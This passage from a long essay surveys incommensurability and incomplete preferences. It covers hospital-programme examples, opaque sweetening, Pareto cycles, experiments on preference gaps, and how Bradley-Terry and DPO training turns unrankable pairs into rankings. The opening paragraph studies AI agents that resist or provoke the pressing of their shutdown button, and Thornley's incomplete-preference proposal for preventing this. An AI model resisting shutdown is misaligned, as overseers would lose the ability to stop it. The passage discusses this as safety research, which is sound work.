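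Thornley also proposes deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. Engineers want an agent that works well but doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* summarises two of his results. First, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Second, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley's idea is to train an agent to have preferences between outcomes only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. It might prefer finishing ten tasks before a noon shutdown to finishing nine, but have no preference between a noon shutdown and an evening one. An agent that was merely indifferent between the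 two times would delay shutdown to finish one extra task, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after that small improvement. The plan would fail if the agent filled in its missing preferences to protect itself from money pumps, so it matters whether Thornley and Petersen are right. The paper instead recommends giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.

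### Taking the sugar

Money pumps involve choices over time. Incommensurability causes a different problem for even a single choice when its outcome is uncertain. Caspar Hare introduced this problem, known as *opaque sweetening*, in *Take the Sugar* (2010).

Suppose the hospital must choose between two contracts before the ministry tosses a fair coin. B+ is a version of B with 8.5 points for fair access instead of 8.

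| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract X | A+ (8.5, 4) | B+ (4, 8.5) |
| Contract Y | B (4, 8) | A (8, 4) |

If the coin lands heads, X gives the hospital A+ and Y would have given it B, and neither is better. If it lands tails, X gives it B+ and Y would have given it A, and again neither is better. But the average total for X is 6.25 and the average total for Y is 6, whatever weight the hospital puts on life-years. (A+ and B+ together score 12.5 at every weight, while A and B together score 12.)

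Hare thinks the hospital should choose X. One argument is that people with different permissible rankings would all choose it. Another, which doesn't involve weights, compares X and Y with a third contract, Z, which is just like Y except that it gives A on heads and B on tails. X is clearly better than Z, because it gives a better version of the same programme however the coin lands. But Y and Z differ only in which side of a fair coin goes with which programme, and it is hard to see why that should matter. So X is better than Y as well.

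The second argument appeals to *stochastic dominance*. Roughly, one gamble stochastically dominates another if each of its outcomes can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the other that is no better, and its outcome is better in at least one pair. Here A+ pairs with A, and B+ with B. Decision theorists almost universally accept that a dominating gamble should be preferred, and this doesn't depend on how much the hospital dislikes risk.

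The opposing argument is that if the manager knew how the coin had landed, she would have no reason to prefer X, whether it was heads or tails. She knows this before the toss, so it is odd for her to insist on X while she doesn't know the result.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) call the principle behind this reasoning *Statewise Negative Dominance*. It holds that X is not better than Y if there is no state in which X's outcome is at least as good as Y's. They list Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield among those who accept it. Hare, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader reject it, and Bader has stressed that it conflicts with stochastic dominance. The hospital's contracts are an example of the conflict, since stochastic dominance implies that X is better and Statewise Negative Dominance implies that it isn't.

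Philosophers had defended theories of how to choose when neither option is better that represent values by a set of functions. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* that these theories all violate a constraint that any satisfactory decision theory must meet. Doody (2019) argues in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that Hare's way of evaluating gambles sometimes requires us to choose an option that is no better than the alternative and may well be worse.

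Doody's complaint is easier to see if the ministry instead draws one of three equally likely cards. On the first two, the contracts give the same results as they did for heads and tails. On the third, X gives A− and Y gives A. X still has the higher average at every permissible weight, by 0.07 to 0.1 points. But X never gives a better result than Y, and on the third card it gives a worse one.

The hospital could consistently choose X in the first case and refuse it in this one. X no longer stochastically dominates Y, because neither of the programmes that Y might deliver is as bad as A−. The only remaining argument for X is the one from averages. That argument is enough for someone who thinks there is a single correct but unknown weight, because X has the higher average whatever the weight is. It is also enough for someone who thinks that "better" is vague, at least if the hospital cares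 only about average totals. People who believe in parity can more easily reject it, because on their view comparing two gambles may involve more than checking each weighting in turn.

### "Not worse" and "at least as good"

It doesn't follow that Y is *better* than X in the three-card case just because it is never worse and is sometimes better. Hedden (2024) shows why in *Parity and Pareto*. He discusses *Strong Pareto*, a principle named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It holds that an option is better overall if it is better for at least one person and at least as good for all the others. Many well-known authors have written "not worse" instead of "at least as good". The two versions are equivalent if the ranking is complete. If it has gaps, the "not worse" version is stronger, and Hedden calls it *Super-Strong Pareto*.

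Super-Strong Pareto leads to cyclic rankings. Suppose a region has two districts and must choose one of four plans, two versions of A and two of B. B− is a slightly worse version of B, scoring 4 and 7.5. Neither version of A is better or worse than either version of B.

| Plan | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B− |
| 2 | A− | A |
| 3 | B | A− |
| 4 | B− | B |

Plan 1 is better than Plan 2 for North, Plan 2 is better than Plan 3 for South, Plan 3 is better than Plan 4 for North, and Plan 4 is better than Plan 1 for South. In each case, the first plan named is not worse for the other district, so Super-Strong Pareto makes it better overall. The ranking is therefore circular. If we replace the two districts with the two sides of a coin, the same circle shows that a gamble isn't always better than another just because it is never worse and sometimes better.

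Hedden explains the difference between Strong Pareto and Super-Strong Pareto in terms of breaking ties. If two plans are equally good for South, an advantage for North breaks the tie. If South's two programmes are incommensurable, there is no tie to break, and a small advantage for North may not settle which plan is better. Accepting Super-Strong Pareto in effect means denying that options can remain incommensurable after a small improvement to one of them. Hedden thinks several influential arguments about population ethics, collective action and risky choice are unsound because they rely on Super-Strong Pareto. He also argues that Broome's case against incommensurability uses this kind of reasoning, and so assumes what it is meant to prove. These criticisms do not affect Strong Pareto, which Hedden and Muñoz had already defended against other objections.

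Sakamoto (2025) finds that circular rankings still arise from an apparently harmless principle, which ranks one option above another only if all but one person prefers it and the remaining person does not prefer the other. The four plans fit this pattern, since each step improves one district's programme and does not make the other's worse. Sakamoto concludes that the problem affects any attempt to evaluate welfare when people's preferences are incomplete, and that avoiding it requires very strong assumptions.

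### A weaker principle about gambles

Statewise Negative Dominance compares what X and Y would deliver when the coin lands the same way. Someone persuaded by stochastic dominance has to give up Statewise Negative Dominance, but might keep a weaker principle. Lederman (2023) formulates one, *Negative Dominance*, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The hospital can therefore prefer X in Hare's case, because A+ is better than A, even though no coin result would give A+ from X and A from Y.

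The principle still excludes some gambles that look good on average. Suppose the hospital can either have programme M, which scores 5.8 on both criteria, or toss a coin between A and B. M's total is 5.8 at every weight. Neither A nor B is better than M, since A scores only 5.6 when the weight on life-years is 0.4 and B scores only 5.6 when it is 0.6. The coin toss averages 6 at every weight, so it beats M at every weight, at least for a hospital that doesn't mind risk, even though the hospital is certain to end up with a programme that isn't better than M.

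Lederman gives a similar example of a consumer who has no fixed rate at which she would trade apples for oranges. She wouldn't accept a swap that gave her four more apples and two fewer oranges, or one that gave her four more oranges and two fewer apples, but she doesn't rank what she has above either swap. A coin toss between the swaps would gain her one apple and one orange on average, and she would like to have one more of each. But she would actually get one of the two swaps, and she prefers neither to what she has.

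Lederman proves that someone with incomplete preferences of this kind can't always satisfy both Negative Dominance and the standard axiom of *Independence*. According to Independence, if we mix each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change. The proof also assumes that the consumer values gambles on a single kind of fruit at their average. Writing (4, 0) for a gain of four apples and (0, −4) for a loss of four oranges, it runs as follows:

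1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is exactly as good for her as (0, 0), and so is a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By Independence, a gamble with an equal chance of each of these four outcomes is also exactly as good as (0, 0).
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The new gamble is better than the old one, so it is better than (0, 0).
4. Two of the new outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, and a toss between them is worth (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, and a toss between them is worth (4, −2).
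5. By Independence again, a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is better than (0, 0). But neither outcome is better than (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman also shows that the conflict remains if the consumer will trade apples for oranges at some rates, and if she is averse to risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake.

The usual response is to keep Independence, as economists must if they represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and value gambles at their expected utility under each. Lederman explores keeping Negative Dominance instead. On his theory, a gamble is worth its average only if all its possible outcomes are comparable. The consumer would then accept an even chance of gaining four of each fruit or losing two of each, but needn't accept the toss between the two swaps, although the two gambles have the same average. The theory also satisfies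 stochastic dominance, so it allows the hospital to take the sugar and still refuse to gamble M on a coin toss. Lederman acknowledges that his theory violates Independence in a new way, which familiar explanations based on risk aversion don't justify, and that he hasn't found a simple formula to represent such preferences.

### Gambles that affect more than one person

Tarsney and colleagues think the conflict is a reason to doubt that incommensurability exists. In their example, a coin toss determines two people's careers, and the lives of an artist and a banker are incommensurable.

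| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | First person a slightly better-off artist, second an artist | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, except that in Lottery 2 the first person would be a slightly better-off artist. Lottery 2 therefore seems better, since it gives the first person better prospects and the second person the same prospects. But whichever outcome of Lottery 1 we compare with an outcome of Lottery 2, at least one person has a different career. If careers are incommensurable, these outcomes plausibly are too. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 isn't better.

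So we have to give up incommensurability, Negative Dominance, or the principle that better prospects for individuals make a lottery better. This conclusion also depends on some background assumptions, such as that if two lives are incommensurable, so are outcomes that differ only in who leads which life. Tarsney and colleagues present the case as an argument for a complete ranking, and extend it to incommensurability from other sources, such as trade-offs between total welfare and equality.

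Some egalitarians already reject the principle about prospects, because they would rather have everyone end up equal than have everyone's chances slightly improved. Bader has said that he would give it up too. It is also not obvious that facts about gambles should determine whether one life is better than another. The comparison of lives might come first, and principles for choosing under risk might have to fit it.

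The two principles also conflict in some infinite cases even when the ranking of outcomes is complete. Tarsney and colleagues construct a pair of lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size. Each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist in the first lottery, and a one-third chance in the second. Yet because of how the lives are distributed, the first lottery is certain to produce more bad lives than good ones, and the second is certain to produce more good lives than bad ones. If at least one of the principles fails in this case, its failure in ordinary cases is less surprising, and the argument against incommensurability is somewhat weaker.

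Tarsney and colleagues suggest that the most natural step for people who want to keep incommensurability is to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, *on every admissible way of completing the ranking*, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The pair of outcomes can differ between completions. Lottery 2 meets this condition. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, its heads outcome is better than anything in Lottery 1, and if the banker's life is better, its tails outcome is better than anything in Lottery 1.

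The hospital's coin toss also passes, since at every permissible weight either A or B scores more than 5.8. This solution appeals to anyone who thinks gaps are due to vagueness, because on that view either A or B is better than M, and it is only unsettled which. It appeals less to someone who thinks it is plainly false that either is better. She can still ask why the hospital should give up M for a gamble that will not leave it with anything better, however the coin lands.

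## Experiments on whether preferences are complete

Suppose the hospital manager has to fund one of the two programmes and picks A. She might prefer A, she might be indifferent and have picked at random, or she might have no ranking of the two and have picked only because she had to. Her choice looks the same in all three cases. To test whether preferences are complete, experimenters need a situation in which someone with a gap in her ranking would act differently from someone without one.

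These experiments study what people prefer, and a gap in someone's preferences doesn't prove that neither option is better. But defenders of incommensurability often appeal to people who know their options well and still can't rank them. So it matters how common such people are, and whether they are actually indifferent or lack information.

### Adding a bonus

An experimenter can distinguish indifference from a gap in the manager's ranking by adding a small bonus to each programme in turn. The manager first chooses between A+ and B, and then, separately, between A and B+. If she is indifferent between A and B, she will take the improved programme both times. If she takes the unimproved programme both times, no complete and transitive ranking can explain her choices, because taking B over A+ implies that she ranks B above A, and taking A over B+ implies the reverse.

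Someone with a gap in her preferences who tossed a coin for each choice would choose this way only a quarter of the time, so the test would miss most gaps. It also counts a slip or a change of mind as a gap.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered participants a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. Participants could commit to either one at once and get a small bonus, or forgo the bonus and keep both options open for a week. Someone who prefers one option should commit to it, and someone who is indifferent should commit to either, so waiting suggests that a person can't rank them. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

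However, people's circumstances can change in a week. Someone who can rank the lottery and the cash today also has a reason to wait if she thinks she may need the cash by next week. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that waiting reveals indecision only if we assume a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility.

### Paying to put off a choice

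In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) shortened the delay to a single session. They showed participants all 26 menus of two or more headsets that could be formed from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, while the other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. If a winner had deferred on that menu, the delay cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

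Of the 154 people allowed to defer, 35% did so at least once, and on average they deferred on about 12 menus. One participant picked headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, and headset Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but deferred when offered only V and Z. She seems to have known that both were better than W and Y without being able to rank them against each other.

If people's preferences are incomplete, forcing them to choose should also make their choices less consistent. In the group that had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who were consistent on the same menus. This leaves 57% and 61%, so most of the difference disappears.

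People may also defer for reasons unrelated to ranking. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, where there was nothing to decide and deferring could only lose money, but 58 people deferred on at least one such menu. The researchers excluded these people, which left 86 in that group, and report that the main results don't depend on the exclusion. The second experiment had no such menus, so nobody can tell how many of its participants would have done the same.

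Another possibility is that people were paying for information. They could try out the headsets before making their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, and how often they deferred did not differ significantly between the two. This counts against the explanation, although deferring was also cheaper in the second experiment.

Answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness give some support to the idea that forced choice makes hesitant people inconsistent. Among participants who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Among those who could defer the choice, the figures were 72% and 78%. But a generally indecisive person may put off choices that she could make if she tried, so the questionnaire can't show that her preferences are incomplete.

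### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl let people hand the decision to a random device instead of letting them wait. Participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out of the urn they had picked. One urn contained red and black balls in known proportions, and the other in unknown proportions. Over 21 questions, the known urn changed from all red to all black, five balls at a time.

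Suppose a participant thinks the unknown urn is as good as a 45% chance of winning. She should pick the known urn whenever it offers more than 45%, and the unknown urn whenever it offers less. She can be indifferent in one question at most. Yet 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis used the random device at least twice. (Cettolin and Riedl left out another 20 who had made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, but got similar results with them included.)

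These people were probably not just careless. When a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of a new group used the device at most once. When the prize for the unknown urn rose to €20, about 60% of another group used the device repeatedly, tending to do so when the known urn offered a higher chance of winning. We would expect this if they had a range of odds in mind for the unknown urn, since a larger prize makes each of those odds worth more.

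But some people may like to randomise even if their preferences are complete. Tossing a coin between a known and an unknown urn spreads the risk, much as dividing money between two funds does. Someone who likes randomising should be willing to pay a little for it, whereas someone who can't rank the urns has no obvious reason to. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of the people with the puzzling pattern behaved as if they had incomplete preferences. About a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Since about half of all participants showed the pattern, roughly a quarter of all participants seem to have had incomplete preferences and no taste for randomising.

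In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out which choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, and count only choices outside that range as evidence that preferences are incomplete. They also conclude that people randomise because they are indifferent, want to spread their risk or can't rank the options.

A simpler method is to ask the same question twice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that many experiments have found that people often answer differently when the same risky choice comes up again, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But switching alone is weak evidence of a gap in someone's ranking, because an indifferent person might also switch, and indifference seems to be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as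 many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most behaved approximately as if they had a complete ranking with at least one tie, and typically more than three.

### Letting people say that they don't know

In the main experiment of *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), 639 online participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them.

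To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from what they said and then choose between two other gambles on their behalf. The algorithm would ignore any pair they said they couldn't rank. Participants therefore had a reason to state any clear preference they had and not to make one up.

Although 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, participants gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have distinguished it from a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The pairs they couldn't rank also tended to differ more in payoffs than the pairs they ranked equally, which makes sense if large trade-offs are harder to judge than small ones.

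But "I don't know" could mean that a person has no ranking, or that she has one and hasn't worked it out. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had used the answer, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which fits both interpretations. Another 200 people compared gambles with hidden payoffs. When each gamble paid $14 in one case and a different unknown amount in the other, 36% said they didn't know their ranking. When complicated formulas replaced some of the payoffs, about half said so. This is good evidence that people use the answer sensibly, but it also shows that they use it when they lack information or can't calculate the payoffs.

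The same participants also had to rank one gamble higher in every comparison. These forced choices contradicted 14% of the preferences they had stated when they were free not to state one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of. If so, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. A typical participant stated a preference in about 45 comparisons. If she made a random mistake in 7% of them, the chance of at least one reversal would be about 96%. Mistakes also seem to have been common, since even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time. More interestingly, pairs with more reversals also tended to be pairs that more people said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80. Some pairs are evidently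 harder to rank than others, but this could be because many people find the two gambles almost equally attractive.

### Uncertain odds or unsettled tastes?

Someone may be unable to rank two gambles because she is unsure of the odds, or because she is unsure how much risk she wants to take. Better information would help only with her doubt about the odds, just as it would help the hospital manager with her doubts about her programmes but not with how to weigh her aims.

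In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, hesitation almost disappeared once people knew all the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti found little difference when they gave new participants the exact probabilities. Of these participants, 37% said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked a pair, compared with 39% of earlier participants. In the main experiment, people who felt unsure of the odds were not much more likely to say they didn't know their ranking than people who felt sure (43% against 36%).

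The tasks may explain the difference. Cettolin and Riedl had participants compare a fixed sum with a list of gambles ordered by probability, so they only had to decide where to switch. Nielsen and Rigotti showed their pairs in random order, and the payoffs varied in both cases. Their result is therefore better evidence that preferences can remain incomplete even with full information, though a person who knows the odds may still not know her own tastes.

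The gaps found in 3% of comparisons between small gambles are a poor guide to how often gaps would occur in more important choices. Every outcome in these gambles was an amount of money, and more money is always better, but careers and hospital programmes have no such common measure. Nielsen and Rigotti expect more incompleteness in more complex choices.

### Language models

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. Reviewing this work in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) points out that experiments on whether models are averse to risk or loss assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Wang therefore argues that these experiments can't reveal incommensurability.

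Forced answers have the same limitation for models as for people. If a model picks programme A in 50 out of 100 conversations and B in the others, it might be treating them as equal or unranked, or it might lack information about them. The probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers don't help to tell these explanations apart, since Wang notes that any of the three could make the probabilities nearly even. Perfectly consistent answers don't prove that a model has no gaps in its preferences, since a model that always picked the option whose name came first in the alphabet would also produce a complete and transitive ranking.

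Wang says that Buyl and colleagues define the cases in which a model needs discretion as those where its principles conflict. He objects that this doesn't identify incommensurability. A rule favouring apples and a rule favouring oranges give opposite answers about whether three apples and four oranges are better than one apple and seven oranges, but a shopper may still prefer one bundle or be indifferent. So a model could identify every conflict between its principles without identifying which ones leave the options unranked.

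Wang concludes that no study had shown that language models can identify options as incommensurable. This seems right for the studies he discusses, because none of them was designed to separate incommensurability from indifference. He also says that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. The human experiments support him about uncertainty, since people also say they don't know when information is missing. But he seems too pessimistic about equality, because the double bonus test can rule out a tie if the chooser is consistent, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had little trouble recognising ties.

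Experimenters could adapt both methods for language models. In separate conversations, they could ask a model to compare A with B, A+ with B and A with B+, and let it answer that one programme is better, that the two are equally good, that it can't rank them or that it needs more information. They should also include a pair of identical programmes, a pair in which one programme dominates the other, and a pair with an important fact missing. A model that said "I can't rank these" just to avoid controversy would probably say it about some of these pairs too. They should vary the order of the programmes, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

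Even a model that passed might only be predicting what people would say. Wang thinks a language model that discusses a choice is playing the part of a decision-maker and has no objectives of its own to weigh. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people regard as incommensurable, but doubts that this is feasible, because few people know the concept and records of choices rarely distinguish incommensurability from indifference. If a model did learn to predict this reliably, its warning that neither of two options is clearly better could still help a hospital manager, even if the model had no objectives of its own.

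## How standard preference learning scores options that people cannot rank

The information recorded in a chatbot's training data partly determines whether it could warn the hospital manager that neither programme is better. Raters usually have to pick one of two replies even if they can't rank them, and the reward model then gives each reply a number. An unrankable pair's effect on the scores depends on the formula that links choices to numbers and on how engineers handle pairs with no clear winner.

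### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Each option x has a score r(x), and the chance that a rater chooses x over y is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses x is 50%. If x leads by 1, it is 73%, and if x leads by 2, it is 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances. Engineers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

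Drago and colleagues point out that standard preference learning assumes an expert can always state a preference or indifference between two options, which is the completeness axiom of decision theory. The model builds in this assumption before anyone collects data, because it gives every option a single number. It allows raters to be inconsistent, because it predicts only the probability of each choice. But it can represent an even split between raters only by giving both options the same score, so it can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that people cannot rank.

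Engineers can also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected replies, a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, show how DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose training should raise a chatbot's average score without moving it too far from its starting version. At the optimum, the score of a reply y satisfies

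r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant,

where π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives the reply, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting version, and β sets how heavily training penalises departures from that version. The constant is the same for all replies to a request, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r. The chatbot's own probabilities then imply a score for every reply, so DPO also produces a complete ranking.

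### A forced choice and a small improvement

Suppose a chatbot has drafted three replies to the hospital manager, one recommending A+, one A and one B. Raters compare each pair 100 times and must pick one reply each time. They pick A+ over A 90% of the time. They can't rank B against either version of A, so they pick at random and B wins half the time.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Best-fitting model |
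|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

No scores can reproduce the raters' choices. B would need the same score as both A+ and A, but then A+ and A would tie. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the general condition. The model fits exactly only if we can give each option a positive number so that the odds of choosing x over y equal x's number divided by y's. The odds of A+ over A must then equal the odds of A+ over B multiplied by the odds of B over A. Here the odds of A+ over A are 9, but the product of the other two odds is 1.

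If the data don't meet this condition, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the observed ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probabilities. In this example, B's score lies midway between the other two by symmetry, so we can set the scores to s for A+, 0 for B and −s for A. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A+ won 90 + 50 = 140 times, so its predicted chances of beating A and of beating B must add up to 1.4. This happens when s is about 0.576, which gives the percentages in the table.

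The fitted scores therefore rank A+ above B and B above A, although raters favoured neither option in either pair. The scores also understate the raters' one preference, for A+ over A.

Pukdee and colleagues show that pairs with more comparisons get more weight in the fit, so B's position also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If the same raters had compared A+ with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting model would predict that A+ beats B 52% of the time and B beats A 69% of the time.

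Raters would also split evenly if half firmly preferred A and half firmly preferred B. This split has a different cause, disagreement between raters, but the model fits the same scores.

### What training does with the scores

Training exaggerates the invented ranking. By the formula for r(y) above, fully optimising the chatbot multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in one of their summarisation runs. At that value, B's lead of 0.576 over A multiplies the odds by about 317. A chatbot that started out recommending A and B equally often would end up recommending B in more than 99% of conversations in which it had to choose between them. With a β of 0.7, which Chen and colleagues used for translation, the figure would be about 69%. (Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the effect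 would be smaller.)

If raters had compared only A and B and split evenly, the two would get equal scores and the chatbot would keep its starting odds between them. The distortion appears when raters also clearly prefer A+ to A, as in the small-improvement argument.

### Calling the pair a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties more than fifty years ago. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge's perception is too blunt to detect very small differences, so the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. If λ stands for e raised to an option's score, their model gives

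P(x beats y) = λ(x) / (λ(x) + νλ(y)),

where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Whatever probability remains after counting wins for x and wins for y goes to a tie.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. It needs only one extra parameter, which describes how common ties are (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's keeps the ratio of the two options' chances of winning at λ(x)/λ(y), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

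Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. They set the parameters so that two options with equal scores tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's model. Training on a pair labelled with a winner pushes the two scores apart, and training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls the difference towards zero.

That treatment is right for two equally good replies but wrong for A and B. Suppose raters always call B tied with both A and A+, but choose A+ over A in 90% of comparisons and A in the other 10%. The best fit of Rao and Kupper's model, with ν at 3, again puts B midway between A and A+. It predicts that B beats A 41% of the time, A beats B 14% of the time and they tie 45% of the time. Even with the tie label, the model still ranks B above A, although no rater ever chose B over A.

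The threshold solves the problem only for a single clear improvement. B can be within the threshold of both A and A+ if its score lies between theirs. But if there are three versions of A, each better than the last by more than the threshold, the best leads the worst by more than twice the threshold, so B can't be within the threshold of both. When the permissible weights on life-years ran from 0.4 to 0.6, every version of A with a life-years score between about 6.7 and 10 was incommensurable with B. That range has room for several improvements that any rater would notice.

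### Leaving the pair out

Engineers can also drop the pair. Drago and colleagues call this a common workaround that attributes the expert's hesitation to irrationality. They cite as an example the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors that introduced modern reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the hospital example, only the comparisons of A+ with A would remain. The data would then say nothing about B's score. We could raise or lower it by 5 points and the fit would be just as good. A reward model still gives B a number, which depends on how it generalises from other comparisons. If longer replies have tended to win elsewhere, for example, B may score higher than A just because the reply recommending it is longer. Discarding the pair avoids the false claim that A and B are equally good, but it doesn't stop the model from ranking them. It also throws away the fact that raters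 hesitated, which Drago and colleagues regard as useful information about where objectives conflict. (Some newer methods keep it by adding a label for pairs that people can't rank.)

Developers of large language models have filtered their data in similar ways, according to two 2024 reports quoted by Chen and colleagues. The Llama 3 team kept pairs in which raters labelled the chosen reply "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar replies. The Qwen2 team generated several replies to each request and had a reward model select the most and least preferred. Drago and colleagues, writing in 2026, still say that practical methods discard pairs that people can't rank. This is compatible with the complaint that raters always have to choose, because engineers can require a choice and later drop the close calls.

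Neither filter is designed to find incommensurable pairs. A rater who can't rank A and B might call one slightly better, in which case the Llama 3 filter would probably remove the pair, or might call one better, in which case the pair would stay in. The Qwen2 method relies on the reward model's scores. If the model has learned the scores in the worked example and has to choose between A and B, it will label B the winner, and an even split among raters will enter the next round of training as a clear preference. If A+ is also available, the model will select A+ and A, the one pair that raters could rank.

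Engineers have a practical reason to drop close pairs. For each sentence in their translation data, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labeled the winner, the trained model translated worse. The same happened with summaries. Performance did not drop in this way when they labeled the pairs as ties and added them to the two extended versions of DPO. But these pairs were nearly equal on a single measure of quality, so the experiment is evidence about ties, not about replies that are good in different ways.

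### How a rational person comes to look careless

Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon examine what a machine would infer about someone who has to choose between options she can't rank. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they suppose that she has two utilities, such as one for life-years and one for fair access. When she has to choose, she gives the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, but w varies from one occasion to the next around an average of t. Their Lemma 4 says that she will choose x over y with a probability of approximately

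Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function. The numerator is x's lead when she uses her average weight. The denominator plays the role of random error and tends to be large when d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, that is, when the two values conflict.

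Suppose the hospital manager's weight on life-years averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the average weight, A+ leads both A and B by 0.25 points. The error term has a standard deviation of only 0.05 against A, so she picks A+ practically every time, but 0.85 against B, so she picks A+ only 62% of the time. She has made no mistake, and she would never choose an option worse on both utilities, but an observer would think that she judges the first pair very precisely and the second carelessly. The Bradley-Terry model can't describe her choices, because it predicts the same choice probabilities whenever the lead is the same.

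The lemma depends on how she chooses between programmes she can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues assume that her weight varies slightly at random, though they note that other random mechanisms have a similar effect. If she instead always favoured life-years in these cases, her choices would look perfectly consistent, and the machine would wrongly treat this habit as a judgment that life-years matter more.

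### Why looking careless matters for deference

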